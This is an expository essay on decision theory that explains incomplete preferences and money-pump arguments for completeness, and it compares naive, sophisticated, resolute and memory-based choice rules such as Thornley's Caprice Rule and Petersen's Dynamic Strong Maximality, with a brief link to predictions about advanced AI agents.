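# Incomplete preferences, memory and the money pump for completeness: how an agent that cannot rank all its options can behave as if it could

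## Incomplete preferences and the money pump against them

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences if there are two options it cannot rank, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor counts them as equal. The young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either care for his mother or go and fight for his country, may be in this position. The standard theory of rational choice rules out such cases with an axiom called completeness, which theorists have questioned since the modern theory began.

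A well-known argument for the completeness axiom uses a money pump, a short series of trades offered to an agent that leaves it with something worse than it had at the start. The agent knows the whole series in advance and accepts each trade without acting against any of its preferences. According to the argument, an agent with complete and transitive preferences never runs this risk.

Philosophers mostly use the money pump argument to show that an agent ought to have complete preferences. Writers on AI safety have used it to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them, because such agents will not waste what they value. This prediction also requires that the agent would avoid the money pump by completing its preferences, and not, say, by remembering what it has turned down and refusing to end up with anything worse.

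### Prospects, preferences and gaps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, which are descriptions of the world that cover everything the agent cares about. A prospect can be a sure outcome, such as a cup of coffee for certain, or a lottery over several outcomes, such as a coin toss between coffee and tea.

The basic relation between prospects is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. If it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, it strictly prefers X to Y ("prefers" without qualification means this). If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent between them. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a preferential gap between them. The agent's preferences are complete if it has no preferential gap between any two prospects.

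Transitivity is a separate condition, which holds if an agent that weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z. Preferences can be transitive but incomplete, and the remaining discussion concerns preferences of this kind.

An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. When the agent's preferences have a gap, several options can be maximal at once, and a natural rule allows the agent to take any of them. The money pump exploits the fact that whether an option is maximal depends on what else is available. An option that was not maximal becomes maximal when the only option the agent preferred to it is removed.

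### The small-improvement test

Whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a preferential gap between them, it has no strict preference and may pick either. Gustafsson points out that merely relabelling all the indifference of an agent with complete preferences as gaps would not make the agent easier to exploit. The distinction therefore has to make some practical difference, and the usual test is whether the agent prefers one of the options once it has been slightly improved.

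The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates this with two pairs of prizes. The first pair is two pots of money, each holding ten dollar bills, and the agent does not care which it gets. If either pot gains an eleventh bill, the agent strictly prefers that pot. The second pair is a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album, and again the agent has no strict preference. If a dollar is added to the egg, the agent may still have none, although it certainly prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg without. A dollar is too little to settle such a hard comparison, though a million dollars might well be enough.

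A slightly better version of a prospect A is called a sweetening of A, written A+, and a slightly worse version is called a souring, written A−. If an agent is indifferent between A and B, any sweetening or souring of either one, however small, will make it prefer one to the other, whereas an agent with a preferential gap between them will still lack a preference after at least some of these changes.

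Preferential gaps can also arise with lotteries. Gustafsson takes an example from Robert Aumann in which someone compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. She prefers the cocoa if coffee is the likely result and the lottery if coffee is unlikely. In between, she may have a gap over a range of probabilities, rather than being indifferent at one exact probability. Shifting the odds by a percentage point within that range would still leave her without a preference.

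The test depends on transitivity. Suppose an agent is indifferent between C and D and strictly prefers C+ to C. It weakly prefers C+ to C and C to D, so by transitivity it weakly prefers C+ to D. If it also weakly preferred D to C+, then by transitivity it would weakly prefer C to C+, which contradicts its strict preference for C+ over C. So it must strictly prefer C+ to D. An agent that lacks this strict preference has either a gap between C and D or intransitive preferences, and the test alone does not show which.

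For this reason, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness. They also suggest that such arguments raise a problem for the possibility of rational choice only if the underlying relation is complete. This makes sense because an agent with complete preferences that fails the test must be violating transitivity. Gustafsson more simply includes insensitivity to some souring in his definition of a gap. If every souring of either prospect would break the tie, he treats the pair as a case of indifference.

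### A ranking and a record of choices

"Preference" has two senses in this literature, and much of the later disagreement comes from switching between them. In the first sense, a preference is an attitude that ranks two prospects, which the agent has whether or not anyone offers them. In the second, it is a disposition to choose, which an observer can record by offering the agent options and noting which it takes.

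Gustafsson uses "preference" in the inner-ranking sense, so that having a preference between X and Y means being disposed to arrive at a certain mental ranking if one compared them. He includes the disposition to meet the worry that completeness would require people to form an opinion about every possible pair of options. A pocket calculator can add any pair of numbers using a small procedure, without storing every sum. On his reading, completeness requires only a similar procedure for comparing options.

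If preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness can seem to follow automatically. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the traditional defence of the axiom, that "people, in the end, make choices". Someone who is made to choose between the egg and the album will take one of them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) similarly contrasts psychological preference, which one would naturally take to be incomplete, with revealed preference, which one would not.

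But that defence overlooks that a person who has to choose may choose arbitrarily, whether they are indifferent between the options or unable to rank them. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, develops a theory of how a rational agent might decide when its preferences do not settle the matter. The paper uses the theory to explain several familiar oddities of human behaviour, including the endowment effect (people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it) and the tendency to stay with the status quo.

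One can also make completeness true by definition, but preferences can then become intransitive. *Constructive Decision Theory* describes how Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, dealt in 1954 with the problem of telling indifference from incompleteness by using the relation "is not preferred to". This relation must be complete, since nobody strictly prefers X to Y and also Y to X. In the egg and album example, the agent does not prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, and does not prefer the album to the plain egg. If Savage's relation were transitive, it would follow that the agent does not prefer the egg with a dollar to the plain egg, but the agent does prefer it. So the agent's preferences, which were transitive and incomplete on the earlier definition, are complete and intransitive on this one.

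Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that in economics generally, an agent's preferences can be incomplete if its welfare judgments define them. If its choices define them instead, sequences of choices can be intransitive. Neither definition is the correct one, but anyone who argues from an incomplete ranking to a claim about behaviour has to justify that step.

### What depends on completeness

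The axiom matters because expected utility theory requires it. In that theory, a function u assigns a number to each final outcome, and the agent ranks prospects by their expected utility. The expected utility of X, written EU(X), is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability in X. The agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so such an agent has no gaps in its preferences. An agent with even one gap therefore cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, at least while the things it ranks stay fixed.

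For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms together yield expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires, roughly, that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is the same. Continuity rules out preferences so lopsided that no change in the odds could outweigh them. Gustafsson offers a money pump for each axiom, or something close to one in the case of continuity. His argument for completeness relies on none of the other axioms. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms, so all three of these arguments lose a premise if the pump for completeness fails.

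### The single-souring money pump

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original money pump in 1955 as an argument against preferences that run in a circle. In Gustafsson's version, a dean offers an academic three posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the assistant post to the full one for the money, but prefers the associate post to the assistant one and the full post to the associate one for the prestige. The dean charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, each of which the academic strictly preferred at the time, the academic is back with the first offer and $60 poorer.

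Two features of this story carry over to other money pumps. The loss need not be in money; any dimension that the agent cares about will do, and an agent indifferent to money loses nothing by handing it over. And for the loss to count against the agent's preferences, the agent must know in advance what offers are coming. Losing to a trader who knows more than you do is bad luck, and need not point to any fault in what you want. (Even the dean's victim could do better by looking ahead, and Gustafsson uses a different pump against circular preferences for that reason.)

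Many writers also call these traps Dutch books, but when applied to completeness the term is only a loose name for a money pump. Strictly, a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone whose credences, or degrees of belief, violate the laws of probability. Suppose I am 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it will not. I may then pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. I have spent $1.20 to receive $1.00 whatever the weather. This loss comes from a fault in my beliefs, which has no bearing on whether I can rank an egg and an album.

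An agent with gaps need not have cyclic preferences, so the pump against it has to work differently. The simplest version, which Gustafsson credits to Ruth Chang's 1997 work, is the single-souring money pump. It needs three prospects, A, B and A−. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and between A− and B. In the example from the small-improvement test, A is the egg with a dollar, B is the album, and A− is the plain egg.

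For the general case, Gustafsson has to assume that if a preferential gap between two prospects remains when one is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. He argues that whatever makes two prospects hard to compare should affect both equally. He considers a possible exception, in which someone has a gap between existing and never having existed. It is hard to say what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. He sets the case aside as irrelevant because never existing cannot be an outcome of an agent's own decision.

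A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face, with a node for each choice and a branch for each option. The tree of this pump has two nodes:

- **Node 1.** The agent holds A. It can keep A, and then the series is over, or it can exchange A for B and go on to node 2.
- **Node 2.** The agent holds B. It can keep B, or exchange it for A−. Either way the series is over.

A plan specifies what the agent will do at each node it may reach, and this tree has three plans. The agent can refuse the first trade and end with A, accept only the first and end with B, or accept both and end with A−. The last plan is dominated because another available plan, refusing the first trade, leads to A, which the agent strictly prefers to A−.

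The agent's preferences still allow it to carry out the dominated plan. At node 1 it holds A and could have B. It prefers neither, so it may trade. At node 2 it compares B with A−. It again prefers neither, so both are maximal and it may take A−. A− is not maximal among all three prospects, because the agent prefers A to it, but it becomes maximal at node 2 because the agent has given A away. The owner of the egg and the dollar thus ends up with the egg alone, although no single exchange went against her preferences. If she had been indifferent between the egg with a dollar and the album, she would have strictly preferred the album to the plain egg and refused the second trade.

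The agent's preferences also do not require this result. It may keep A at node 1, or trade it for B and keep B at node 2. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each node would end with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. A pump is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the agent could rationally do something else at one or more steps. The single-souring pump is non-forcing. The likelihood of the loss depends on how the agent connects its choices at the two nodes, which naive, sophisticated and resolute agents do differently.

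A would-be exploiter has little reason to set up such a scheme. If the agent stops after one trade, the exploiter has given up B for A, which may not be a bargain. Gustafsson accepts that non-forcing pumps are implausible as schemes of exploitation, but he holds that an agent which makes both trades has chosen irrationally, since it paid for something it could have kept for free. He then constructs a longer pump that is forcing, given his assumptions about how a careful agent reasons.

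## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice in the two pumps

An agent could avoid any loss in the single-souring pump by refusing every trade unless it strictly preferred the offer. Writers in this debate therefore also test agents against a second pump, where refusing to trade is a mistake.

### The single-sweetening pump

The single-sweetening pump uses the same tree as before, except that at node 2 the agent can exchange B for A+ instead of A−. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A, but has a preferential gap between A and B and between A+ and B. If A is again the egg with a dollar and B the album, A+ is the egg with two dollars.

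Keeping A is now the dominated plan, because the agent could have had A+ by making both trades. But if the agent compares only A with B at node 1, it finds no reason to trade.

An agent that keeps A has lost nothing it started with. Gustafsson condemns knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free, and this agent has paid nothing. He treats giving an exploiter something for nothing as a separate worry from choosing a plan when a better one was available. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) also treats immunity to money pumps as a less demanding goal than avoiding dominated strategies. But the prediction that advanced agents will not waste what they value requires them to meet the more demanding goal, since forgoing a dollar is as wasteful as losing one. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent opportunistic if it never accepts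 a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, and asks whether agents with incomplete preferences can meet this standard.

### Myopic choice and the status quo rule

An agent chooses myopically if it assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. In both pumps, such an agent never faces a pair of options that it can rank, so it may choose either option at every node. It can end with A− in the souring pump and with A in the sweetening pump. If it tosses a fair coin at each node, it keeps A in the sweetening pump half the time.

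Only the failure in the souring pump depends on the gap in the agent's preferences, since a myopic agent with complete and transitive preferences that had traded A for B would refuse to trade B for A−. In the sweetening pump, a myopic agent may keep A if it is indifferent between A and B, and will keep A if it strictly prefers A to B. An agent that keeps A misses A+, which it prefers, so completing a myopic agent's preferences may not help it here.

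Under the status quo rule, an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. The rule comes from Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), which describes an agent that prefers to keep whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or pepperoni. Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference, since an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth if swapping were free. He models the agent as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. One member wants pepperoni with or without mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms with or without pepperoni, so the committee never exchanges one pizza for the other.

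An agent that follows this rule passes the souring pump by keeping A. It doesn't need foresight or a record of its past choices, because with transitive preferences a series of strict improvements cannot leave it worse off than when it started. It also keeps A in the sweetening pump, but that is the dominated plan, so it fails there every time, whereas the myopic coin-tosser fails only half the time.

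Wentworth originally held that such an agent need not follow a dominated strategy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdraw that claim. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change it only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they start with mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy, and if they had anchovy, David would veto a change to pepperoni. They can therefore remain stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Mushroom is A, anchovy is B and pepperoni is A+.

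Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to complete them in advance. They acknowledge that their set-up makes the agent myopic when it trades but far-sighted when it commits. They suggest that the set-up could still describe a myopic agent whose preferences were shaped by a designer or by evolution. Petersen replies that they assume both myopia and a rule that favours the current holding, and that an agent with gaps need not choose that way.

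### Naive choice

A naive agent looks at the outcomes of all the plans still open to it, picks an acceptable one and starts on it. It does not consider whether it will later depart from the plan, and at the next node it repeats this procedure with the plans that remain.

In the sweetening pump, the plans available at node 1 lead to A, B and A+. The agent rules out A because it prefers A+. Both remaining plans begin by trading A for B, so it trades. At node 2 it may keep B or take A+, and neither result is dominated.

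In the souring pump, the plans open at node 1 lead to A, B and A−, and the agent rules out A−. It may then set out for B, intending to keep it. But at node 2 only B and A− are left, and because the agent considers only what is still open, it no longer objects to A−. It may drop its plan and take A−, which it rejected at node 1.

The agent follows the same procedure in both pumps, but the results differ because the options come in a different order. In the sweetening pump, the agent can choose the dominated option, A, only while A+ is still available, whereas in the souring pump it can choose the dominated option, A−, only once A is no longer available.

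### Sophisticated choice

A sophisticated agent predicts what it would choose later and treats those choices as fixed when it chooses now. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, calls this approach consistent planning and credits it to Robert Strotz's 1955–56 work. Theorists usually interpret it as a game between successive selves of one person, each controlling only the choice at their own node.

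The agent makes its predictions by backward induction, working from the last choice back to the first. Suppose the dean will offer at most three exchanges to the academic whose preferences run in a circle. At the third, the academic would exchange the associate professorship for the full one. Accepting the second exchange therefore means ending with the full professorship, $60 poorer. The academic prefers the assistant professorship after paying only $20, so would refuse the second exchange. Accepting the first exchange therefore means ending with the assistant professorship, $20 poorer. The academic prefers this to the original offer, so accepts the first exchange and refuses the second.

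This reasoning works because the academic has a strict preference at every node, which settles the prediction. An agent with a gap between its options at node 2 cannot work out from its preferences which it would take. It might still know in some other way, for example if it has a settled habit of picking one particular option when it has no preference and predicts that habit correctly.

In the souring pump, such an agent never ends with A−. If it predicts that it would take A− at node 2, its choice at node 1 is in effect between A and A−, so it keeps A. If it predicts that it would keep B, its choice at node 1 is between A and B. It may trade A for B, but it then keeps B as predicted.

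In the sweetening pump, the outcome depends on whether the agent's habit is to exchange B for A+ or to keep B. If the agent predicts that it would make the exchange, it compares A with A+ at node 1 and trades. If it predicts that it would keep B, it compares A with B, finds no preference and may keep A. If it does, it ends with A when it could have had A+, even though its prediction was correct.

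The status quo rule is a habit of this kind. In the sweetening pump, a naive agent that follows the rule sees a plan that leads from A to A+, which it strictly prefers, so it trades A for B. At node 2 it does not strictly prefer A+ to B, so it keeps B. It has abandoned its plan, but B is not dominated. A sophisticated agent that follows the rule foresees that it would stop at B. It does not strictly prefer B to A, so it refuses the first trade. Because it predicted its own behaviour correctly, it ends with A, which is dominated by A+.

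For Gustafsson, a plan is available if the agent can intentionally follow it from the start. This agent therefore has the option of getting A+, even if it would in fact keep B. Its habit is the only obstacle, since nothing in its preferences prevents it from forming the intention to take A+ and acting on it at node 2.

### Resolute choice

A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out. Edward McClennen developed this approach in 1990. In David Gauthier's version, the agent keeps to its plan even at a node where it would now prefer to do something else. Writers on AI alignment discuss an informal version called "updatelessness".

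In the souring pump, the resolute agent rules out A− at the start and plans for A or B. If it plans for B, it trades once and refuses the second offer. In the sweetening pump, it rules out A and plans for B or A+. In both pumps, it avoids ending up with an option worse than another it could have had. To do this, it has to remember its plan, but not the options it has turned down.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* calls psychological feasibility the fundamental problem with this approach, because an agent may be unable to make itself follow a plan that it no longer wants to follow. The problem is milder in the two pumps. An agent that planned to keep B does not prefer A− to B when the second offer comes, so it can keep B without acting against any preference. Gustafsson has other objections to resolute choice, about whether an earlier plan can give an agent a reason to choose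 one way now.

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, distinguishes two ways to understand the plan's effect. The plan may make A− impermissible although the agent still has no preference between A− and B. Or it may change the agent's preferences, so that at node 2 the agent prefers B to A−. On the second reading, the agent escapes the pump by acquiring the preference it lacked, at least for the time being. The agent makes the same trades on both readings.

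Seamus Bradley also considers the objection that an agent may not have foreseen the later offer. A resolute agent that learns of A− only after trading A away has no plan to refuse A−. Bradley gives this objection little weight, because it is unclear how far an agent's choices should fit together when it did not know what was coming.

The table shows what each agent may end up with if it does not remember the options it turned down. The sophisticated agents in the table predict their later choices correctly.

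| Mode of choice | Souring pump (A− is dominated) | Sweetening pump (A is dominated) |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A, B or A−: can fail | A, B or A+: can fail |
| Status quo rule, applied myopically | A: passes | A: always fails |
| Naive | A, B or A−: can fail | B or A+: passes |
| Sophisticated, would keep B at node 2 | A or B: passes | A or B: can fail |
| Sophisticated, would exchange B at node 2 | A: passes | A+: passes |
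| Resolute | A or B: passes | B or A+: passes |

### When the agent cannot predict its own choice

Without a settled habit, backward induction cannot predict what the agent will choose at a gap. As Petersen notes, the method is also undefined when the agent is indifferent between its later options, but this is harmless if its preferences are transitive, because it then ranks both options the same way against A and does not need to know which it would take. With a gap, the prediction matters. In the souring pump, the agent has no preference between A and B but strictly prefers A to A−, so it may trade if it would keep B but must not trade if it would take A−.

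Suppose the agent knows only that, if it trades A for B at node 1, it will go on to take A− with probability q. Trading then amounts to accepting a lottery L that gives A− with probability q and B otherwise. The pump doesn't specify enough about the agent's preferences to determine how L compares with A.

A common model, of the kind Petersen uses, represents an agent with gaps by a set of utility functions. The agent strictly prefers one prospect to another if every function in the set gives it the higher expected utility, and it has a gap if the functions disagree. For the egg and the album, the set could contain just two functions, with values in dollars. One values the album at $99 more than A, and the other at $99 less. Both value A− at $1 less than A.

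On the function that favours the album, the expected value of L minus the value of A is

99(1 − q) − q = 99 − 100q.

This is positive whenever q is below 0.99. On the other function, L is worse than A whatever q is. So the agent strictly prefers A to L only if q is above 0.99. If q is one half, it has a gap between A and L and may trade, knowing that it has an even chance of ending with A−. More generally, if the function most favourable to B values it at b more than A, and souring lowers A's value by d on that function, the threshold is b/(b + d). When d is small compared with the range of disagreement about B, the agent must be almost certain that it would take A− before it strictly prefers not to trade.

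On both functions, however, the agent could do better than L. It could keep A with probability q at node 1, and otherwise trade for B and keep it. It would then have the same chance of getting B as before, but would get A instead of A−, which is worth an extra q dollars on either function. But at node 1 the agent has no way to make sure that it will keep B at node 2.

The sweetening pump is the reverse case. Suppose the agent would take A+ with probability r and otherwise keep B, and that both functions value A+ at $1 more than A. On the function that disfavours the album, trading is better than keeping A only if r − 99(1 − r) is positive, so r must again be above 0.99. Otherwise the agent may keep A. A sophisticated agent that knows only the odds of its later choice can therefore fail both pumps.

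Gustafsson proposes a more cautious method for such cases, precautionary backward induction. For each option, the agent lists the results that could follow if it makes no irrational choices later. It must reject one option in favour of another if some possible result of the first is worse than some possible result of the second, and no possible result of the second is worse than any possible result of the first. In the souring pump, trading could lead to B or A−. A− is worse than A, and A is not worse than either B or A−, so the agent must keep A. In the sweetening pump, trading could lead to B or A+. A is worse than A+, and neither B nor A+ is worse than A, so the agent must trade. It passes both pumps without having to estimate any probabilities.

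This may seem too cautious for an agent that is certain it would keep B in the souring pump. Gustafsson replies that he assumes nothing about what the agent believes. He thinks even an agent with a firm habit of keeping B would not be irrational if it took A− at node 2, because A is no longer available by then. He places the mistake at node 1, where the agent gave up A, which it preferred to A−.

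Precaution is no help if every first step leaves a dominated result open, as in the holiday puzzle that Seamus Bradley takes from Brian Hedden. On Monday you put $50 into one of two boxes, one of which holds tickets for a safari and the other for a scuba diving holiday. On Tuesday you choose a box. You cannot rank the two holidays, even with $50 added to one of them. Wherever you put the money, you may take the other box on Tuesday and get a holiday without the $50 you could have had with it. Each Monday choice has a possible result that is worse than a possible result of the other, so precautionary backward induction rejects neither. A resolute agent avoids this by planning to take the box it puts the money in. In Gustafsson's longer pump, the agent's precaution is itself used to force a loss on it.

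### Splitting the problem

In 1995, Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed another way to continue when backward induction reaches a tie at a node. The agent splits the problem into parts, each assuming a particular choice at that node. It solves each part, compares the solutions, and adopts the one it likes best, or any of the acceptable ones if it cannot rank them.

In the souring pump, the acceptable results are A and B if the agent assumes that it would keep B at node 2, but only A if it assumes that it would take A−. The agent therefore chooses between A and B, and A− is not among the solutions. In the sweetening pump, the acceptable results are A and B if the agent assumes that it would keep B, but only A+ if it assumes that it would take A+. When the agent compares these three results, it rules out A because it prefers A+.

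The agent also has to carry out the solution it adopts. If it solved the souring pump again at node 2, it would still find both B and A− acceptable. Rabinowicz's agent follows its plan as long as it lacks "a positive reason for deviation", and a gap is not such a reason. It resembles a resolute agent in this respect, but it considers only plans that never require it to act against its preferences at a later node.

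According to Petersen's Proposition 4, splitting does not always guarantee opportunism for agents that choose by strong maximality, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Such an agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another, then any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose it is indifferent between X and Y, strictly prefers Z to Y, and has no preference between X and Z. Both X and Z are maximal, but only Z is strongly maximal, because the agent considers X exactly as good as the eliminated Y.

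Richard Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be transitive if they need not be complete. He requires only Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict preference. He shows that strong maximality always leaves the agent at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy this condition. Proposition 4 covers all agents that satisfy it, including those with intransitive preferences.

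Splitting can fail such an agent even in a small decision tree. At node 1 it can take X or go on to node 2, where it can take Y or Z. It strictly prefers Y to X and Z to Y, but has no preference between X and Z, perhaps because it has never compared them. At node 2 it would take Z, so there is no tie to split there. At node 1 it therefore compares X with Z and finds both acceptable. It may then take X, although it could have had Y, which it strictly prefers.

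Petersen gives two reasons for the failure. First, backward induction involves only local comparisons, so in this tree the agent eliminates Y at node 2 and never compares it with X. Second, strong maximality violates Set Expansion, the condition that if two options are both acceptable in a small set and one remains acceptable when the set grows, the other must too. Here X and Z are both acceptable when they are the only options, but only Z is acceptable once Y is added.

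The failure in this tree requires intransitive preferences. If the agent's preferences were transitive, it would prefer Z to X and would go on to node 2. Transitivity rules out every failure of this kind in a finite tree whose offers the agent knows, provided the agent compares the solutions of all the parts and carries out the one it adopts. If a plan leads to a dominated result and the agent's preferences are transitive, the tree must also contain a better result, which the agent strictly prefers to the dominated one and to which it prefers nothing else in the tree. No local comparison can eliminate that better result, so it will be the solution of at least one part, and the agent will reject the dominated result when it compares the parts. For agents with intransitive preferences, Petersen replaces strong maximality with his own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, which also checks each plan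 against the plans that were open to the agent earlier.

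## Choice rules that remember what was turned down

A naive agent can fail the souring pump because it stops taking A into account once it has traded A away. In 2023 Thornley proposed a policy that corrects this. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down an option X never later chooses anything it ranks strictly below X.

In the souring pump, an agent that trades A for B has turned down A. At node 2 it can keep B, because it does not prefer A to B, but it cannot take A−, because it prefers A to A−. The agent therefore ends with A if it refuses the first trade and B if it accepts. Its preferences have not changed, and it could take either B or A− if it had not previously turned down A.

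The policy also helps a sophisticated agent that has no settled habit and so cannot predict its choice at node 2. Once it adopts the policy, it can predict that it would keep B, so it can make the first trade without risking A−.

The policy also solves the holiday puzzle, where precautionary backward induction did not help. If you put the $50 in the safari box on Monday, you turn down the scuba holiday with $50, even though nobody offered it to you as a separate item. On Tuesday the other box holds the scuba holiday without the money, which is worse than what you turned down, so you take the safari and the $50. For the policy to work in general, an agent must treat every result it could have reached but no longer can as one it turned down.

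### Why the policy never conflicts with a preference

Thornley argues that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers are coming, and it can predict its later choices by backward induction. This matters because a policy that prevented losses by making the agent act against its preferences would be a poor defence of incomplete preferences.

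The policy never excludes an option while permitting a worse one. Suppose it excluded Y but permitted Z, although the agent strictly prefers Y to Z. The policy excludes Y only if the agent has turned down some X that it strictly prefers to Y. By transitivity, the agent also strictly prefers X to Z. The policy therefore excludes Z too, which contradicts the assumption that it permits Z.

This part of the proof needs only transitivity. The other two assumptions ensure that the policy always leaves the agent something to choose. Suppose an agent can either keep A or go on to a node where it must take A− or a still worse prospect, A−−. If it went on, the policy would exclude both. But an agent that knows the offers can work out that going on means ending with A−, and since it strictly prefers A, it keeps A. Thornley claims more generally that when such an agent does go on, at least one result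 ahead of it is no worse than anything it could have had instead.

The claim holds only if the agent predicts which option it will choose, not just the odds of each. Suppose it can take A, take B, or go on to a second node where it must take A− or B−. It has two utility functions. One values A at $100 and B at nothing, the other does the reverse, and both value the soured versions, A− and B−, at a dollar less. If the agent expects to choose between A− and B− by tossing a coin, going on is worth $49 on both functions. That is more than B is worth on the first function and more than A is worth on the second, so the agent strictly prefers neither A nor B to going on. But if it goes on, the policy will exclude both remaining options, because A− is worse than A and B− is worse than B. The agent can avoid this by including the policy in its predictions, because it then foresees that it would have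 no permitted choice at the second node and does not go there.

In a longer series, the agent must also apply the policy to the outcomes its choices lead to. Suppose it has traded A for B and can now keep B or go on to a node that offers only A− and A−−. It has no preference between B and A−, so its preferences alone would let it go on, even though both options at that node are worse than the A it gave up.

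An agent with transitive preferences can always avoid dead ends in a finite series of known offers. The series must contain at least one result, M, such that the agent strictly prefers no other result in the series to M. Since the agent turns down nothing it prefers to M on the way there, the policy never excludes M. If the agent heads for M from the start, it will always have a permitted choice.

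The policy covers only options the agent turned down earlier, so it does not protect the agent in the sweetening pump. At node 1 the agent holds A and has not yet turned anything down, and if it keeps A, it gives up A+ in that same step. A sophisticated agent that follows the policy but habitually keeps B at node 2 may therefore still end with A when it could have had A+.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's Caprice Rule, which he proposed in reply to Wentworth and Lorell, guards against both pumps. An agent following it has a set of utility functions and compares whole sequences of trades, including the one in which it refuses them all. It rejects a sequence if another available sequence has a result that is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily, perhaps at random, among the sequences that remain.

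The two functions used earlier for the egg and the album both put A− a dollar below A and A+ a dollar above it. In the souring pump, the agent rejects the sequence that ends with A−, because refusing the first trade leaves it with A, which is better on both functions. The functions rank A and B differently, so the agent may choose either. In the sweetening pump, it rejects the sequence that ends with A, because making both trades leads to A+. It may choose B or A+.

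This test for rejecting a sequence is slightly easier to meet than the earlier model's definition of strict preference, which required Y to have a higher value under every function. Suppose gift wrapping is worth a dollar under one of the agent's functions and nothing under the other. Under the Caprice Rule, the agent will not choose an unwrapped egg when it could have had the same egg wrapped, even though the two are equally valuable under one function. The difference does not matter for the two pumps, because the added or missing dollar changes the value under both functions.

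What the rule permits depends on what "available" means. If the agent applied the rule at node 2 of the souring pump only to the sequences still open, it would again find A− acceptable. Thornley takes the Caprice Rule to imply his original policy, so a sequence that the agent has passed up must still count against the ones that are left. The rule also implies that the agent does not settle for an option if it could later have one that it strictly prefers. To follow this second part, the agent must know what it will be able to get, so uncertain offers raise a further difficulty.

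### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Both of Thornley's rules rely on transitive preferences. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, also works for agents whose preferences satisfy only Suzumura consistency, because it builds on Richard Bradley's strong maximality.

Richard Bradley motivates strong maximality with a teacher who knows three pupils' marks only as ranges. Ann has 80–90 in maths and 60–70 in English, Bob has 56–65 and 66–75, and Carol has 75–85 and 55–65. If two ranges overlap, the teacher treats the pupils as level in that subject. Ann ranks above Bob because she is better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked.

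Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Nobody ranks above Ann or Carol, so both are maximal. But Ann ranks above Bob, which rules him out, and it would be odd to reject Bob while accepting Carol, who ranks exactly level with him. So only Ann is strongly maximal.

An option is strongly maximal in a set if the agent strictly prefers nothing in the set to that option, or to any option linked to it by a chain of indifferences within the set. Bradley proves that if the agent's preferences are transitive, the strongly maximal options are the same as the maximal ones. Readers who accept transitivity can therefore read "strongly maximal" as "maximal" in what follows.

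*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies this test to plans and adds a condition about the past. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan at a node if

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans open at that node, and
- (b) no other plan that is strongly maximal there was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

The agent has to look back only for condition (b). The rule has the intended effect if one plan counts as more choiceworthy than another when it was strongly maximal at some earlier node and the other was not. If S(n) is the set of plans that are strongly maximal at node n, the agent may follow plan p at n if p is in S(n) and no rival in S(n) was in S(m) at an earlier node m where p was not. If "more choiceworthy" just meant "strictly preferred", the rule would fail in the souring pump, because the only rival to A− at node 2 is B, and the agent never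 strictly preferred B to A−.

In the souring pump, S(1) contains the plans that lead to A and B. If the agent trades, S(2) contains the plans that lead to B and A−. Of these, only B was acceptable at node 1, so condition (b) excludes A−. In the sweetening pump, condition (a) excludes A at node 1 because A+ can be reached from there. The agent therefore trades, and at node 2 it may choose B or A+, since both were acceptable at node 1.

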